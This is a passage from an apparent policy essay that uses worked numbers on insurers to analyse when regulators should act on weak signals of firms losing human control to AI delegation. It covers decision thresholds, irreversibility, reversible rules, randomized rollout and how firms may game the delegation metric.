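Now suppose that losing control costs an insurer $10 million and that a temporary rule, which requires it to keep staff who can settle claims by hand, costs $1 million. If the rule always works, a false alarm wastes $1 million. A miss costs $9 million, because the insurer loses $10 million but saves the cost of the rule. Let *p* be the probability that an insurer will lose control without the rule. Acting is cheaper on average when

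(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm < *p* × cost of a miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

The probability is 40/140, or 29%, among flagged insurers and 10/860, or 1.2%, among the rest, so the regulator should act only on the flagged ones. This policy has an avoidable cost of $190 million, made up of $100 million for false alarms and $90 million for misses. Doing nothing would cost $450 million, and applying the rule to everyone would waste $950 million.

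The signal would be less useful where loss of control is rarer. If only 5 insurers in 1,000 were going to lose control, the same error rates would produce about 4 correct flags and 105 false ones. A flagged insurer would then have less than a 4% chance of losing control, which is below the threshold. A signal that justifies a rule in insurance might therefore justify only an inspection in another sector.

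The threshold also depends on how well the rule works. If the rule saves only half of the insurers that would otherwise lose control, it prevents an average of $5 million in losses for each one, so a miss costs $4 million and the threshold rises to 20%. If it saves one in five, the threshold is 50%, and the regulator should no longer impose the rule on flagged insurers, even though the signal is as accurate as before.

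### Acting early on a weak signal

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible, which is the main argument for acting before the evidence is good. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability needed to justify acting falls to 0.1%. Regulators use similar reasoning when they grant accelerated approval to drugs for deadly diseases on weaker evidence. Waiting may also remove the means of recovery, since people who can do the work without AI will eventually retire.

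Others worry more about the damage that rules can do. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions could make matters worse if AI resembles earlier technologies, and instead recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A rule that forces hospitals to use slower human review could harm patients every day, while the catastrophe it guards against might never happen. Aducanumab is a cautionary example from medicine. It cost $56,000 a year when it went on sale, and three of the FDA's advisers resigned over its approval.

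Irreversibility is a good reason to lower the threshold, but a threshold that is too low makes the signal useless. At a threshold of 0.1%, even the unflagged insurers, at 1.2%, would need the rule, so the regulator would impose it on everyone and could stop measuring delegation. A signal can change the decision only if the threshold lies between the probabilities for high and low readings. For the whole economy, nobody can calculate those probabilities from past cases. One expert might put the risk at 0.05% and another at 5%, and they would disagree about whether to act even if they agreed on how much harm acting or waiting could do.

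Critics of weak proxies are most persuasive when they question whether the rule itself would help. Even a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can justify a burdensome rule, but only if the rule is more likely to prevent the loss than to cause it. Doctors prescribed encainide to prevent deaths from arrhythmia after heart attacks, and it increased them.

Cheap rules that regulators can easily reverse are therefore the best candidates for early action. They should expire on a fixed date unless direct tests show that they help. The regulator should also set up a comparison before the rule starts, because once the rule covers every flagged insurer, none are left to compare them with. The FDA wants confirmatory trials underway before approval for the same reason. The regulator could choose 70 of the 140 flagged insurers at random to start first. If 29% of the others lost control and the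 rule halved that figure, the study would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the benefit, so it would probably need more insurers. People who want to act early may object to leaving 70 insurers unprotected, and their objection becomes stronger as the evidence for the rule improves.

### Rechecking the signal once firms respond to it

Once the rule takes effect, insurers know that leaving more than 60% of claims unreviewed will cost them $1 million. Some will hire reviewers. Others will have someone click "approve" on enough claims to stay just below the limit. Suppose half of the 40 flagged insurers that were going to lose control do this. The signal then misses 30 of 50 cases instead of 10. The regulator may not notice, because the flagged list looks much as it did before.

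The rule can also make a good signal look bad. If flagged insurers keep control because the rule works, their flags will look like false alarms. The regulator can check for this by comparing these insurers with flagged insurers that have not yet started.

To find the missed cases, inspectors would have to test a random sample of insurers that the signal did not flag. The risk in this group has risen from 1.2% to 3.4%, so a sample of 100 would contain an average of three or four failures instead of about one. Chance could easily hide that difference in a single year, so the regulator would need larger samples or several years of results. FAS recommends that the FDA review its surrogates every year and stop using those without good evidence. Delegation signals need such reviews at least as much, because insurers, unlike tumours, can change their behaviour when they learn how regulators will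 measure it.
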